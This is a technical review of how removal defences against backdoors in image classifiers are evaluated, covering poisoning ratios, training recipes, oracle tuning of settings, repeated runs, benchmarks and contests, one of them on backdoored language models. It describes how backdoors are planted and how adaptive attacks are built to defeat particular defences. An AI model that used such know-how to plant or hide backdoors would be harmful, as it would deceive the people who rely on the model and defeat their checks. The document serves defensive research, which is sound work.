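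Attack success after CLP, by contrast, mostly kept rising with the poisoning ratio, which Wu and colleagues attribute to more neurons taking part in the backdoor. ANP and I-BAU did fairly well at all five ratios, apart from a few attacks. Against SIG, ANP pruned 328 neurons at 5% poisoning and 466 at 10%, and it separated triggered images from the target class better at the higher ratio. A comparison at 10% alone would therefore tend to favor fine-tuning methods and disadvantage CLP.

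The poisoning ratio can also affect reported accuracy losses. When Xu and colleagues raised the ratio for BadNets from 5% to 20%, the reported loss fell for all eight methods they tested. The heavier poisoning had already lowered the poisoned models' accuracy, so there was less accuracy to lose. The loss did not fall in any of four similar comparisons with two other attacks, so readers cannot apply a simple correction to results from different ratios.

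### The same attack from two training recipes

Two poisoned models can match in every setting that papers usually list and still respond very differently to the same repair. Fine-tuning removed BadNets from all 11 BackdoorBench models but from only 1 of the 8 that Xu and colleagues trained. In both cases, the trigger was a 3×3 patch, the target was class 0, and the defender fine-tuned on 5% of the training data for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. NAD also left attack success at 1.4% on BackdoorBench's models and 48% on Xu and colleagues' models.

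BackdoorBench trained its poisoned models for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, while Xu and colleagues used 40 epochs at 0.1. The poisoning ratios and the exact networks also differed, so this comparison alone cannot show that the training settings were responsible.

Xu and colleagues therefore trained new victim models in their own set-up, all at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained three for 100 epochs and three for 40. The table shows the average results of applying the same six repairs to each group.

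| Method | Attack success left, 100-epoch victims | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success left, 40-epoch victims | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.0% | 2.6 | 13.2% | 2.3 |
| Fine-pruning, last convolutional layer | 2.0% | 1.5 | 11.9% | 2.0 |
| Fine-pruning, all layers | 1.6% | 7.1 | 2.0% | 7.9 |
| NAD | 2.4% | 2.0 | 44.3% | 1.3 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.5% | 6.3 | 1.4% | 5.0 |
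| ANP | 90.1% | 0.0 | 94.7% | 0.0 |

The choice of poisoned models changes which method looks best. On models trained for 100 epochs, fine-pruning all layers seems needlessly destructive, because fine-tuning, NAD and pruning only the last layer removed the backdoor with less than half the accuracy loss. On models trained for 40 epochs, those three methods left average attack success above 10%, and only Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning all layers brought it below 5%. ANP had no effect on either group because its limit on accuracy loss stopped it from pruning anything.

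With three victims per group, the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference between 2% and 44% for NAD is hard to dismiss. The longer training also left a slightly weaker backdoor, with attack success of 90% before repair against 94% to 95% for the shorter training. Xu and colleagues could not tell whether the longer training itself or the weaker backdoor explained the difference. The learning rate was not the whole cause, since it was the same in both groups. In BackdoorBench itself, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed 33 of 33 BadNets backdoors, but only 15 of 33 after a change to the learning-rate schedule alone.

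Training details that papers rarely report can also change the poisoned model. Pang and colleagues compared three ways of combining clean and poisoned images when training a BadNets model, all of which would be labelled "BadNets" in a results table. Attack success was 72% when they added poisoned images to every batch, 59% when they mixed them into the dataset at random, and 22% when they kept the two apart and gave the poisoned images a small weight in the loss.

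A full description of a victim model therefore includes the number of epochs, the learning rate and its schedule, the data augmentation and the way poisoned images enter each batch. Shared checkpoints remove the need to reproduce all this, but if every method is tested only on BackdoorBench's victim models, the ranking applies only to backdoors trained in the same way.

### Checking that the backdoor took hold

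Training on poisoned data does not always produce a working backdoor. Xu and colleagues ran BackdoorBench's WaNet attack with eleven random seeds. Attack success was between 94% and 99% in eight runs, but 37%, 64% and 75% in the other three. Clean accuracy was normal in those three, so only a test with the trigger could reveal the problem.

A study that trains a single WaNet victim this way has roughly a one in four chance of getting a weak one. Any repair could then look effective, because there is little backdoor to remove. DER could instead make a repair look ineffective, because it cannot exceed 0.68 for the 37% model. If two methods are tested on different seeds, the one that gets the weak victim may appear better or worse depending on which score the paper uses.

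Xu and colleagues therefore require attack success of at least 90% before they score any defence on a victim. The cut-off made no difference for WaNet, because any value between 76% and 93% would have accepted the same eight models. They found that the check is most necessary at low poisoning ratios. When they repeated part of their work with 1% poison, most victims failed the check, and they discarded those results.

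A fixed cut-off of 90% excludes some attacks entirely, including many clean-label attacks and the all-to-all attack on Tiny ImageNet that reached only 28%. A backdoor that works half the time could still be dangerous, but under this rule nobody would test whether removal methods can deal with it. Researchers can keep weak attacks in a separate group with a lower cut-off, provided that they set that cut-off before running any repairs and apply it to every method.

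The number of runs in which an attack fails to take hold is also worth reporting, because readers need to know if it works in, say, only eight of eleven runs to judge how serious a threat it is. Failures may also result from a fault in the training code. Correcting BackdoorBench's learning-rate schedule, for example, made WaNet take hold in all eleven runs.

### Matching across methods, varying across attacks

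If every method faces the same trigger, the comparison will not reveal a weakness they all share, and it will favour any method that the trigger happens to suit. Abad and colleagues surveyed defence papers and found that most evaluations use simple, visible patches and rarely consider triggers that are hard to see. Even a perfectly matched comparison on such patches could be a poor guide to how the methods perform against other triggers.

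Testing a removal method only on BadNets could be misleading. Xu and colleagues ran fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on BackdoorBench's poisoned models with the benchmark's usual settings. The three methods removed BadNets every time, but against four other attacks at the same poisoning ratio, they succeeded in only one of 69 cases in total.

Experiments should test every method on the same poisoned models, and those models should vary in trigger, poisoning ratio and training recipe. The results table can then have one row for each kind of poisoned model and one column for each method. Some rows should differ in only one property, such as the poisoning ratio (1%, 5% and 10% with the same 3×3 patch), so that readers can see what caused a change. An average over all the rows can mislead, because if four rows out of five use small patches, it mostly reflects how well each method handles small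 patches.

Tests that use only fixed triggers, however varied, cover only attackers who ignore the defence. Pang and colleagues recommend testing against progressively harder attacks. These start with a fixed trigger such as BadNets, move to attacks that optimise part of the trigger or optimise the trigger and model together, as IMC does, and end with an attack designed for the specific defence. One defence they studied repairs a model by retraining it on slightly perturbed images. They adapted IMC to this defence by training the poisoned model in the same way, which left the repair little to change. They found that larger triggers made such adapted attacks more effective because the attacker had more pixels to adjust.

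Attacks of this kind need a different poisoned model for each removal method, because each model is built to defeat that method. The attackers' resources can still be matched by giving every adapted attack the same limits on trigger size, transparency and poisoning ratio, the same access to training and the same computing time. Otherwise, a method could look stronger because its attacker had fewer resources.

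## Choosing settings and repeating runs

Even when all methods start from the same victim models and clean images, researchers still have to choose each method's settings. They can try several pruning thresholds, learning rates or stopping points and keep whichever leaves the lowest attack success on triggered test images. That score is oracle information, which a real defender would not have. If researchers use it for tuning, the published result depends on knowledge of the trigger, even if the method itself does not.

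When Xu and colleagues first ran NAD, it removed the backdoor from none of their 14 victims, because they had fine-tuned the teacher at a learning rate that left its backdoor intact. With a teacher that had lost the backdoor, NAD succeeded on 13 of the 14. A defender would have no direct way to tell whether the teacher still had its backdoor.

### The pruning threshold for ANP

BackdoorBench's code for ANP tries a range of pruning thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest attack success on the test set, among those that satisfy

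|Q − Q₀| / Q₀ < 0.1

where Q₀ is the model's clean accuracy before pruning and Q its accuracy afterwards. A model with 93.7% accuracy may therefore lose up to about 9.4 points.

Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that does not use attack success. It picks the highest threshold, and so the most pruning, within the same accuracy limit. They did not need to train anything, because the code had saved the results for every threshold. They applied both rules to the victims and to their never-poisoned twins, the controls with at most ten altered images.

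| Attack | Twin's accuracy loss, threshold chosen by attack success (points) | Twin's accuracy loss, most pruning allowed (points) | Backdoors removed, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.49 | 6.44 | 11 of 11 |
| WaNet | 1.78 | 6.79 | 8 of 8 |
| Blended | 3.86 | 5.95 | 6 of 8 |
| Trojan | 6.53 | 6.53 | 5 of 5 |
| SIG | 7.27 | 7.27 | 5 of 5 |

Four other attacks showed the same pattern as the first three, with increases of 1.45 to 4.35 points. Xu and colleagues had predicted that the two rules would agree within one point on BadNets, but the difference was 3.95 points (95% interval 2.35 to 5.55).

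Choosing by attack success made ANP look less harmful to models that had no backdoor, but did not help it remove more backdoors. The two rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on poisoned models, but in only 35 of 110 runs on twins. A twin has no backdoor, so its attack success varies between thresholds only by chance, and the lowest value often comes from a threshold that prunes almost nothing. The Trojan and SIG results probably fit this explanation too. Their twins failed the test for a clean control because they still responded to the trigger more than 5% of the time, so there was a real effect for the oracle rule to reduce.

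The change also affects how ANP compares with other methods. On BadNets twins, SAU lost 2.70 points and I-BAU lost 5.70. ANP lost less than both under the oracle rule and more than both under the blind rule, although its interval overlaps with I-BAU's.

The 6.44-point figure depends on the accuracy limit, because a rule that prunes as much as possible will use up much of the loss it is allowed. A stricter limit can leave the backdoor in place. Under the two-point limit in Xu and colleagues' own experiments, ANP removed only 3 of 14 backdoors and left an average attack success of 51%. A defender using ANP must choose the limit without knowing how much pruning will remove the backdoor.

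### Separate settings for clean and poisoned data

Knowing whether a backdoor exists is also oracle information. The ABL paper reported no significant loss of accuracy when ABL trained on clean data. In *Trap and Replace*, Wang and colleagues ran ABL on clean CIFAR-10 with its default settings for poisoned data and got 72.7% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for normal training. They believe the ABL paper used different settings for clean and poisoned datasets. A defender who doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned would have to use the same settings in both cases.

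This suspicion rests on one comparison, not on the original experiment's records. The loss is plausible because ABL makes the model unlearn the examples that ABL flags as suspicious, and if no examples are poisoned, all of the flagged ones are good. In BackdoorBench's framework, Xu and colleagues also found that ABL ruined 41 of 50 never-poisoned twins.

### How much the settings matter

Wu and colleagues varied one important setting for each of several methods on CIFAR-10, against BadNets and a blended attack at 5% poisoning. For the pruning methods ANP and CLP, changing the pruning setting strongly affected both attack success and clean accuracy. For NAD, they varied the weight placed on making the student imitate the teacher. A high weight severely reduced clean accuracy, while a low one failed to remove the blended backdoor. Changing the setting they tested for I-BAU made little difference.

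Oracle tuning is therefore likely to help ANP, CLP and NAD more than it helps I-BAU. But a sweep over one setting cannot show that a method is easy to tune. Wang and colleagues found that I-BAU's published settings gave unsatisfactory results on a different network, so they had to search over two of its learning rates.

Clean accuracy alone can be a bad guide to the right setting. Wang and colleagues' method trains the network to reconstruct its input images as well as classify them, which is meant to keep the backdoor out of most of the network. They tested the method with different weights on the reconstruction task, using an attack with an invisible trigger.

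| Weight of the reconstruction task | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 85.08% |
| 1 | 53.77% | 83.70% |
| 10 | 0.74% | 84.01% |
| 20 | 1.04% | 81.37% |

A defender who chose the weight with the highest clean accuracy would set it to 0, which turns the protection off. Clean accuracy differs by only 0.3 points between weights of 1 and 10, but the backdoor works more than half the time at a weight of 1 and almost never at 10.

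### Policies for tuning

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its official code, which they consider the only fair and realistic choice. They note that most papers found their settings by experiment and gave no clear way to choose them in an unknown situation. They accept that using the defaults probably made them underestimate several defences.

Using default settings takes little work and prevents researchers from tuning a favoured method more than its rivals. But defaults suit the datasets and networks on which the method was developed, so a method built for CIFAR-10 has an advantage on that dataset. They can also reflect oracle information, since developers may have chosen them by looking at attack success on common attacks. BackdoorBench's ANP code uses the oracle rule unless it is changed.

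Another policy is to tune every method equally, which Abad and colleagues recommend for any study that tunes at all. In *Trap and Replace*, Wang and colleagues tuned some methods but not others. They tried 15 combinations of learning rates for I-BAU and five values of one setting for ANP, but used the published settings for NAD and ABL because the networks were the same. They kept the settings with the "best overall performance" without defining that phrase, so readers cannot tell whether attack success affected the choice.

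Trying more settings tends to lower the best measured attack success even if all the settings work equally well. Suppose the measurements vary around the same average with independent, normally distributed errors. The lowest of five is typically about 1.2 standard deviations below that average, and the lowest of 15 about 1.7. Choosing the setting on one group of victims and reporting results on another removes this advantage from luck. If both groups carry the same trigger, however, the tuning still uses information the defender would not have, because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger.

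A defender can choose the strongest setting that keeps accuracy above a limit on validation images from the clean-data budget, as in the blind rule for ANP. The limit must be the same for every method, because it largely determines how much accuracy each one loses.

The defender can also plant a backdoor with a simulated trigger in a spare model, tune the removal method on that model, and apply the chosen settings to the suspect model. This uses only information the defender has. However, settings that remove a backdoor with a patch trigger may fail on one with a warping trigger, so a study should tune on some kinds of attack and test on others.

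An oracle-tuned result can still be useful as an estimate of the best a method could do, if the paper labels it as oracle-tuned. Results from default settings or a blind rule give a better idea of what a defender would get.

Coding errors can affect results as much as tuning does. Xu and colleagues first ran the Neural Cleanse search on rescaled images in a way that kept it from reproducing the real patch's white pixels. After they fixed this and another error in the search, it flagged all 14 backdoored models instead of 9, and average attack success after repair fell from 37% to under 1%. Their first version of fine-pruning let later training restore the channels that had been removed. Researchers can check that their code reproduces a published result before they conclude that a failed baseline is a weak method.

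### Contests with hidden triggers

A contest can enforce blind tuning if the organisers plant the backdoors and keep the triggers secret. The IEEE Computer Society (2023) reported that its Trojan Removal Competition received 1,706 valid submissions from 44 teams. Six teams did better than the published methods used as baselines. The winners, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, reduced attack success to 0.12% with a recovery accuracy of 98.14%. The organisers also found that many classic methods damaged the model, and that some worked only on certain datasets or networks.

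These results show that good recovery is possible, but they are weaker evidence about blind removal because the announcement doesn't say whether the triggers were secret or how much feedback the teams received. The average team made about 39 submissions, which would allow a lot of tuning if each one returned an attack success rate.

The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a contest on backdoored language models, separated tuning from testing. In the development phase, teams received clean and poisoned validation sets, so they could measure attack success and tune freely. For the test phase, they received new models and unlabelled inputs. The contest's *Competition Rules* allowed three entries a day in each track during development, but only five in total for the test. In the test phase, the method also had to finish within 24 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, and the top three teams had to submit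 their code.

The test was only partly blind. The teams had no training data, clean reference model or description of the backdoor. However, they submitted predictions for both clean and triggered inputs, so they had access to triggered inputs, which a blind defender would not have. The organisers also supplied several backdoored models for a task, and the baseline method averaged their weights.

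The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* describes the score as performance on clean inputs minus attack success, but the challenge's results page uses the geometric mean of performance and backdoor mitigation. The table shows average scores over six tasks. The clean reference is a model trained without a backdoor.

| Entry | Development phase | Test phase |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 93.10 | 90.98 |
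| Clean reference | 90.51 | 87.45 |
| Baseline (weight averaging) | 87.38 | 81.15 |

The clean reference model helps explain why scores fell in the test phase. On one multilingual task, the winner's score dropped by 16 points, but the clean model's dropped by 20, so the new task was probably harder for any model. On the two classification tasks, the baseline lost 14 and 13 points while the clean model lost only 2 and 4, so the baseline was probably less effective against the new backdoors. Even the baseline beat the clean model on both text-generation tasks, so the clean model's score is not an upper limit. This may be because averaging several models can improve them whether or not they have backdoors.

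TrojAI, a US research programme, ran a series of contests for detecting backdoors. Teams submitted software to a server run by NIST, the US standards agency, which can keep both the test models and the triggers hidden from the teams. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives results over 17 rounds for three teams that reconstructed triggers. Their methods were consistently good at ranking backdoored models above clean ones, but their cross-entropy, which also penalises confident mistakes, varied more between rounds. A detector may therefore rank models well and still need a new cut-off for each round, which would matter for a method such as Neural Cleanse that repairs only the models it flags. These results concern detection, but a removal contest could work the same way, with the server running each method on hidden backdoored models and scoring the repaired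 ones.

### Sources of variation

Results can differ between runs even when the settings are the same. Abad and colleagues repeated a test ten times on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and BadNets at 0.5% poisoning. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A single run could therefore be misleading about whether a method removes the backdoor, even if it gives a reasonable estimate of the accuracy the method preserves.

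Part of this fluctuation may come from which 250 training images the attacker altered, since Wu and colleagues found that this choice matters more at low poisoning ratios. The removal method also adds variation through the order of its batches, random resets or the starting point of a search, and the choice of clean images adds more.

Suppose a study trains V victims, draws C sets of clean images for each, and runs the method D times on each set. If σᵥ, σ_c and σ_d are the standard deviations due to the victim, the clean-data draw and the method's seed, the variance of the average result is

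σᵥ²/V + σ_c²/(V·C) + σ_d²/(V·C·D)

Extra clean-data draws or repeated repairs do not reduce the first term. For example, if σᵥ is 10 points of attack success and the other two standard deviations are 5 each, 30 runs on three victims, with ten draws per victim, give a standard error of 5.9 points. Spreading the 30 runs across 30 victims reduces it to 2.2 points.

Xu and colleagues therefore repeat everything from the poisoning onwards. Each run has a new victim, a new twin and new repairs. They report

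average ± t · s / √n

where n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation between them, and t depends on n. For a 95% interval, t is 4.30 with three runs and 2.23 with eleven.

The number of runs needed depends on the method. In eleven runs on BadNets twins, the interval for the accuracy loss was ±0.07 points for fine-tuning and ±2.10 for ANP. With the same spread, three runs would give about ±0.3 for fine-tuning, which would be precise enough for many purposes, and ±7.8 for ANP, which would be nearly useless. Xu and colleagues also predicted the accuracy that a method leaves on one twin from its results on the others. The average error was at most 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, but between 1.58 and 6.79 for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL. All the methods ran on the same twins, so the larger errors must come mainly from the methods.

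### What an interval should cover

A claim that a method removes BadNets from a ResNet-18 is about victim models in general, so its uncertainty interval should account for variation across victims, clean-data draws and the method's seeds. For the owner of one particular model, the useful interval keeps the victim fixed and varies only the clean-data draws and seeds. Neither interval applies to a different attack or network, however many seeds the study uses.

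Researchers can compare two methods by running both on each victim and calculating the interval from the differences in their results. A victim that is unusually hard to repair then affects both methods, so much of its effect cancels out. This requires repeated runs of every method. Wang and colleagues gave error bars from three runs for their own method against four attacks, but none for the methods they compared it with.

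Counts of successful removals also need confidence intervals, because a few trials leave the true success rate uncertain. If a method succeeds on three victims out of three, the exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 29% to 100%. With eleven successes out of eleven, the lower end rises to 72%.

Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the average, standard deviation, interquartile range and coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. The coefficient can mislead when a repair succeeds. If attack success averages 1% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the coefficient is 100%, although every result may be harmless.

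Repeating runs cannot reveal an error that every run shares. When Xu and colleagues corrected an error that linked the attacker's choice of images to the defender's, successful removals in their main CIFAR-10 experiments fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48. For fine-pruning of the last convolutional layer, they fell from 18 of 32 to none.

### Running time

Computing time limits both which defences a defender can use and how fairly researchers can tune them. Abad and colleagues found that few papers report it. They recommend reporting a defence's running time alongside that of the undefended model on the same hardware. They also recommend measuring it on clean models, because some defences took much longer when there was no backdoor and others took less time.

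A method that needs 15 trial settings takes roughly 15 times as long to tune as to run, unless one run can produce results for many settings, as with ANP's thresholds. A paper can therefore report the time for the final repair, the number of settings tried and the total tuning time. Saving the results of every trial also lets others apply a different selection rule later without further training, as Xu and colleagues did for ANP.

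Time and memory limits can leave results missing. In Abad and colleagues' tests, three defences failed to finish within ten hours in some settings, and some ImageNet-1K runs failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory. If a study leaves such runs out of a method's average, the average covers only the cases the method could handle. Counting these runs as failures within the stated budget avoids this problem, provided every method had the same hardware and time limit.

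Repeating every experiment takes a lot of computing time. Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days, or about an hour and a half each, and ten repetitions of the whole set would take more than four and a half years on the same hardware. Researchers with limited resources can repeat a few representative settings, starting from the poisoning step, and run the rest once, as long as they do not rank methods on differences smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

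## Surveys and benchmarks across many settings

Repeated runs show how reliably a method works in one setting, but not whether it works on other attacks, datasets and networks. To find out, researchers have run large benchmarks and counted what published papers tested.

### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. They took 181 from nine leading AI and security conferences and added the fine-pruning and STRIP papers, because later papers often use these two methods as baselines.

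| What the papers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Released source code | About 80% |
| Tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Tested an attacker who adapts to the defence | About 58% (55% at AI conferences, 67% at security conferences) |
| Reported clean accuracy | About 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Tested on ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Reported running time | About 5% |
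| Measured how well hidden the attack was | 9 of 183 papers |

A typical paper used three datasets, one to three kinds of network and at most five attacks. The networks were usually ResNets, and the most common attacks were BadNets and the blended attack, both from 2017. Abad and colleagues call SIG the newest of the five most common attacks and date it to 2021, but its paper appeared in 2019. The most common baselines are old too, and none is newer than ABL, which is from 2021.

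This pattern continues in recent work. In 2025, for example, Iwahana and colleagues tested their latent-shift method on three datasets, mainly with a ResNet-18, against six attacks published between 2017 and 2021. Their baselines were newer and included SAU, FT-SAM and TSBD (2024).

The survey's summary statements are less reliable than its counts. According to its introduction, over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but according to its conclusion, 73% were tested only on those two. The first is more plausible because most papers used three datasets. The introduction also claims that researchers "almost never" test adaptive attackers, which the 58% figure contradicts.

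A survey like this can show which settings researchers neglect, but not that a method would fail in them, because a method tested only on CIFAR-10 might work well elsewhere. The counts also don't measure quality, since a paper with a weak adaptive attack counts the same as a paper with a strong one. The survey also leaves out journals and other conferences, and it combines removal methods with detectors and special training procedures.

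Tests with newer attacks give some reason to worry about the neglected settings. *IU* (2026) presents an attack on ImageNet-1K whose triggers are hard to see. With 1% of the dataset as clean data, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD usually lowered the attack's success by less than 5%. But the test limited the drop in clean accuracy to 2%, so stronger repairs might have done better. Researchers who propose an attack also have little reason to look for the settings that would remove it.

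### Three benchmarks

Benchmarks run the same methods in many settings, so they can test things that a survey cannot. The table compares BackdoorBench with the two other large studies.

| | Wu and colleagues (BackdoorBench) | Dunnett and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Attacks | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K |
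| Networks | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large | ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121, ViT-B/16 |
| Poisoning ratios | 0.1% to 10% | 1%, 5%, 10% | 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% |
| Results | 11,492 attack–defence pairs | 122,236 runs | 2,798 successful runs |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The other networks are convolutional.

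Each study covers the same number of defences, but the selection differs. Dunnett and colleagues tested only methods that repair a finished model without using poisoned data. BackdoorBench includes at least six defences that look for poisoned examples in the training set. Abad and colleagues ran their full set of experiments on only two of the blind removal methods described earlier, NAD and I-BAU. They used Neural Cleanse only to detect backdoors.

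All three studies have gaps. Combining all of BackdoorBench's attacks, defences, poisoning ratios, datasets and networks would give 15,360 pairs, and about a quarter of these are missing. Dunnett and colleagues would have needed 138,240 runs to test all 16 of their methods in every setting. They ran Neural Cleanse only on CIFAR-10, because it needs more computation as the number of classes grows, and the I-BAU code did not work with MobileNet.

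The studies are not fully independent either. Dunnett and colleagues built their benchmark on BackdoorBench's code and used its default attack settings, so a fault in that code could affect both sets of results.

### Whether newer methods beat the old ones

Dunnett and colleagues used fine-pruning as the baseline for pruning methods and plain fine-tuning as the baseline for methods that retrain the weights. They compared the medians across all settings of attack success, loss of clean accuracy and recovery of the correct labels.

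None of the other pruning methods improved on fine-pruning's overall medians, though ANP, BNP, CLP and NPD came close. AWM and RNP preserved accuracy but left attack success high. Both were designed to improve on ANP, but ANP consistently did better. Neural Cleanse was clearly worse than fine-pruning at stopping the attack and restoring the correct labels.

Fine-pruning fine-tunes the network after pruning, while methods such as ANP, BNP and CLP only prune. This gives it an advantage unrelated to how it chooses channels, so the comparison does not show that removing the least active channels is the best way to prune. A fairer test would add the same fine-tuning step to every pruning method.

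Only FT-SAM and SAU beat plain fine-tuning on both attack success and recovery of the correct labels. Their attack success also varied less, but they lost more clean accuracy. NAD was about as good as fine-tuning, with more variable accuracy. FST had slightly lower attack success and slightly higher accuracy than fine-tuning, but it was worse at recovering the correct labels. I-BAU was worse than fine-tuning on all three scores.

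Dunnett and colleagues conclude that progress since 2018 has been smaller than most papers claim. Their evidence supports this for default settings and small clean sets of at most 100 images per class. It is less informative about how well the newer methods could perform with more data or better settings. All four of their networks were convolutional, so the conclusion may not hold for transformers.

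BackdoorBench reports more favourable results. Wu and colleagues found that most defences reduced the backdoor's effect without greatly reducing clean accuracy. Their example uses PreAct-ResNet18 models at 5% poisoning, where methods such as fine-tuning and NAD had more clean CIFAR-10 images than Dunnett and colleagues ever provided.

### Effects of the attack

In BackdoorBench, most defences had a high DER against BadNets, but DER was low against the blended attack on all four datasets. Dunnett and colleagues also found the blended attack hard to remove, along with SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. BNP worked well against BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colours in an image, but had the worst results of any method against the blended attack. FT-SAM was more consistent, but it was also less effective against the blended attack and SSBA. SAU was less effective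 against SSBA and WaNet.

Dunnett and colleagues also grouped the attacks by whether the trigger stays the same for every image. Most methods did better against attacks whose trigger changes. Although a changing trigger is harder to reconstruct, most of these methods do not try to reconstruct one. The changing-trigger group also combines very different attacks, including SSBA (one of the two hardest), WaNet, BPP and an input-specific patch attack called IAB.

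Part of the difference could come from how BackdoorBench trains its models. Xu and colleagues found that its settings for WaNet, BPP and IAB never lower the learning rate. Some WaNet models trained this way have weak backdoors, which would reduce attack success after any repair. But fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the WaNet backdoor more often after they corrected the schedule, in 33 of 33 cases instead of 21 of 24. The schedule therefore does not fully explain why these backdoors were easier to remove.

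The form of a trigger did not predict which removal method would work, either. Some methods search for a small substitute trigger by limiting the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which favours patches. Others limit the sum of the squared changes, which favours faint changes spread over the image. Dunnett and colleagues found that the first limit gave no clear advantage against patches and the second did not ensure success against the blended attack or SSBA, although they had expected each to suit the kind of trigger it favours.

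### Effects of the dataset and network

Most BackdoorBench defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the three smaller datasets, possibly because 5% of the training set gives a defender far fewer images per class on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Dunnett and colleagues used the same number of images per class for every dataset, and attacks still succeeded more often after ANP, FT-SAM, NPD and SAU as the task became harder.

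A method can also do well on one network and poorly on another. CLP lost much more accuracy on EfficientNet than on the other networks, while ANP and NPD left higher attack success on MobileNet. SAU's results varied least. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with the uncorrected WaNet schedule, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD succeeded in a total of 21 of 24 cases on PreAct-ResNet18 but only 6 of 12 on VGG-19. The VGG-19 figure comes from four victim models, whose clean accuracy varied widely before repair.

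The network also affects how well the attack itself works. Wu and colleagues found that BadNets was particularly strong on VGG-19, while SSBA, WaNet and BPP were generally weaker on it than on networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. To investigate, they gave each network a set of images, half clean and half with the trigger, and found the images that activated each neuron most. For each layer, they recorded the highest share of triggered images among any neuron's top images. This share was high where the attack worked well, and on VGG-19 it was sometimes low even in the last layers. They suggest that residual connections may amplify the backdoor's signal, but they call these observations preliminary.

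Attack success after repair is therefore hard to compare across networks unless the benchmark also reports each victim's attack success beforehand.

### A consistency score that rewards ruined models

Abad and colleagues tested on ImageNet-1K, where the differences were much larger. On CIFAR-100, they found that NAD had the best overall balance of clean accuracy and attack success. Averaged over their attacks and networks, it left 20% to 33% attack success, depending on the poisoning ratio, with 62% to 65% clean accuracy. I-BAU left about 25% attack success but only about 40% clean accuracy.

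Even NAD's result was good only compared with those of the other methods. The four networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when trained without an attack or defence, but applying NAD to models with no backdoor lowered the average to 68%.

On ImageNet-1K, both methods destroyed the models. Clean accuracy was between 1% and 2% after I-BAU and 0.1% after NAD, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Attack success after I-BAU was below 5%, so a reader who saw only that score would think the repair had worked.

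After NAD, average attack success on ImageNet-1K was 50% for most poisoning ratios and also 50% for unpoisoned models. This is probably because each ruined network predicted the same class for every image, so attack success was 100% if that class was the target and zero otherwise. One average was 42.9%, or three sevenths, which fits a mix of 100% and zero results. These figures therefore don't show whether a backdoor survived.

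NAD does not always destroy the accuracy of ImageNet models. Schneider and colleagues and *IU* both limited NAD's accuracy loss to 2%, and most of the backdoor survived. Abad and colleagues used the default settings from the official code, which were probably too strong for this dataset. The studies suggest that NAD needs different settings on ImageNet, but none found settings that both removed the backdoor and kept the model useful.

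To measure how well a defence carries over between datasets, Abad and colleagues introduced the mean absolute difference score (MADS):

MADS = (1 / (E · D)) · Σₑ Σᵢ |ASRₑ,ᵢ − μₑ|

E is the number of experiments and D is the number of datasets. ASRₑ,ᵢ is the attack success rate remaining in experiment e on dataset i, and μₑ is the average of that experiment's rates over the datasets. A low score means attack success is similar on every dataset.

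The score takes no account of how high attack success is, or of clean accuracy. The table uses invented results from one experiment.

| Method | ASR on MNIST | ASR on CIFAR-100 | ASR on ImageNet-1K | MADS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable repair that weakens on harder data | 1% | 5% | 15% | 5.3 |
| No repair at all | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Repair that makes every model give one wrong, non-target answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

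By this score, the only useful method is the worst of the three. Something similar happened in the real experiments, where I-BAU, *Trap and Replace* and PDB (which plants a protective backdoor during training) scored near zero. Abad and colleagues point out that, on ImageNet-1K, I-BAU and *Trap and Replace* reduced accuracy to zero or near it and PDB failed completely. MADS is useful only for comparing methods that keep clean accuracy high and attack success low on each dataset.

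Other low attack success rates in this benchmark may come from attacks that were weak before any defence. On CIFAR-100, WaNet's average success rate was below 50% on each of the four undefended networks. AdvDoor and Narcissus almost never worked on MNIST or ImageNet-1K, and Abad and colleagues left out some of those results. The undefended models also differed in ways that poisoning is unlikely to explain. A ResNet-18 trained on clean ImageNet-1K data had 57.7% accuracy, while the poisoned versions averaged between 63.8% and 65.2%. Differences of a few points between defences on this dataset may therefore not mean much.

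### What a test on BadNets alone would miss

In Xu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD each removed the backdoor from all 11 BadNets models, but together they succeeded in only one of 69 attempts on other backdoors. Those attempts covered the three methods on 23 CIFAR-10 models: eight with the blended attack and five each with LF, FTrojanNN and Refool. LF uses a smooth pattern as its trigger, FTrojanNN hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, and Refool adds what looks like a reflection in glass.

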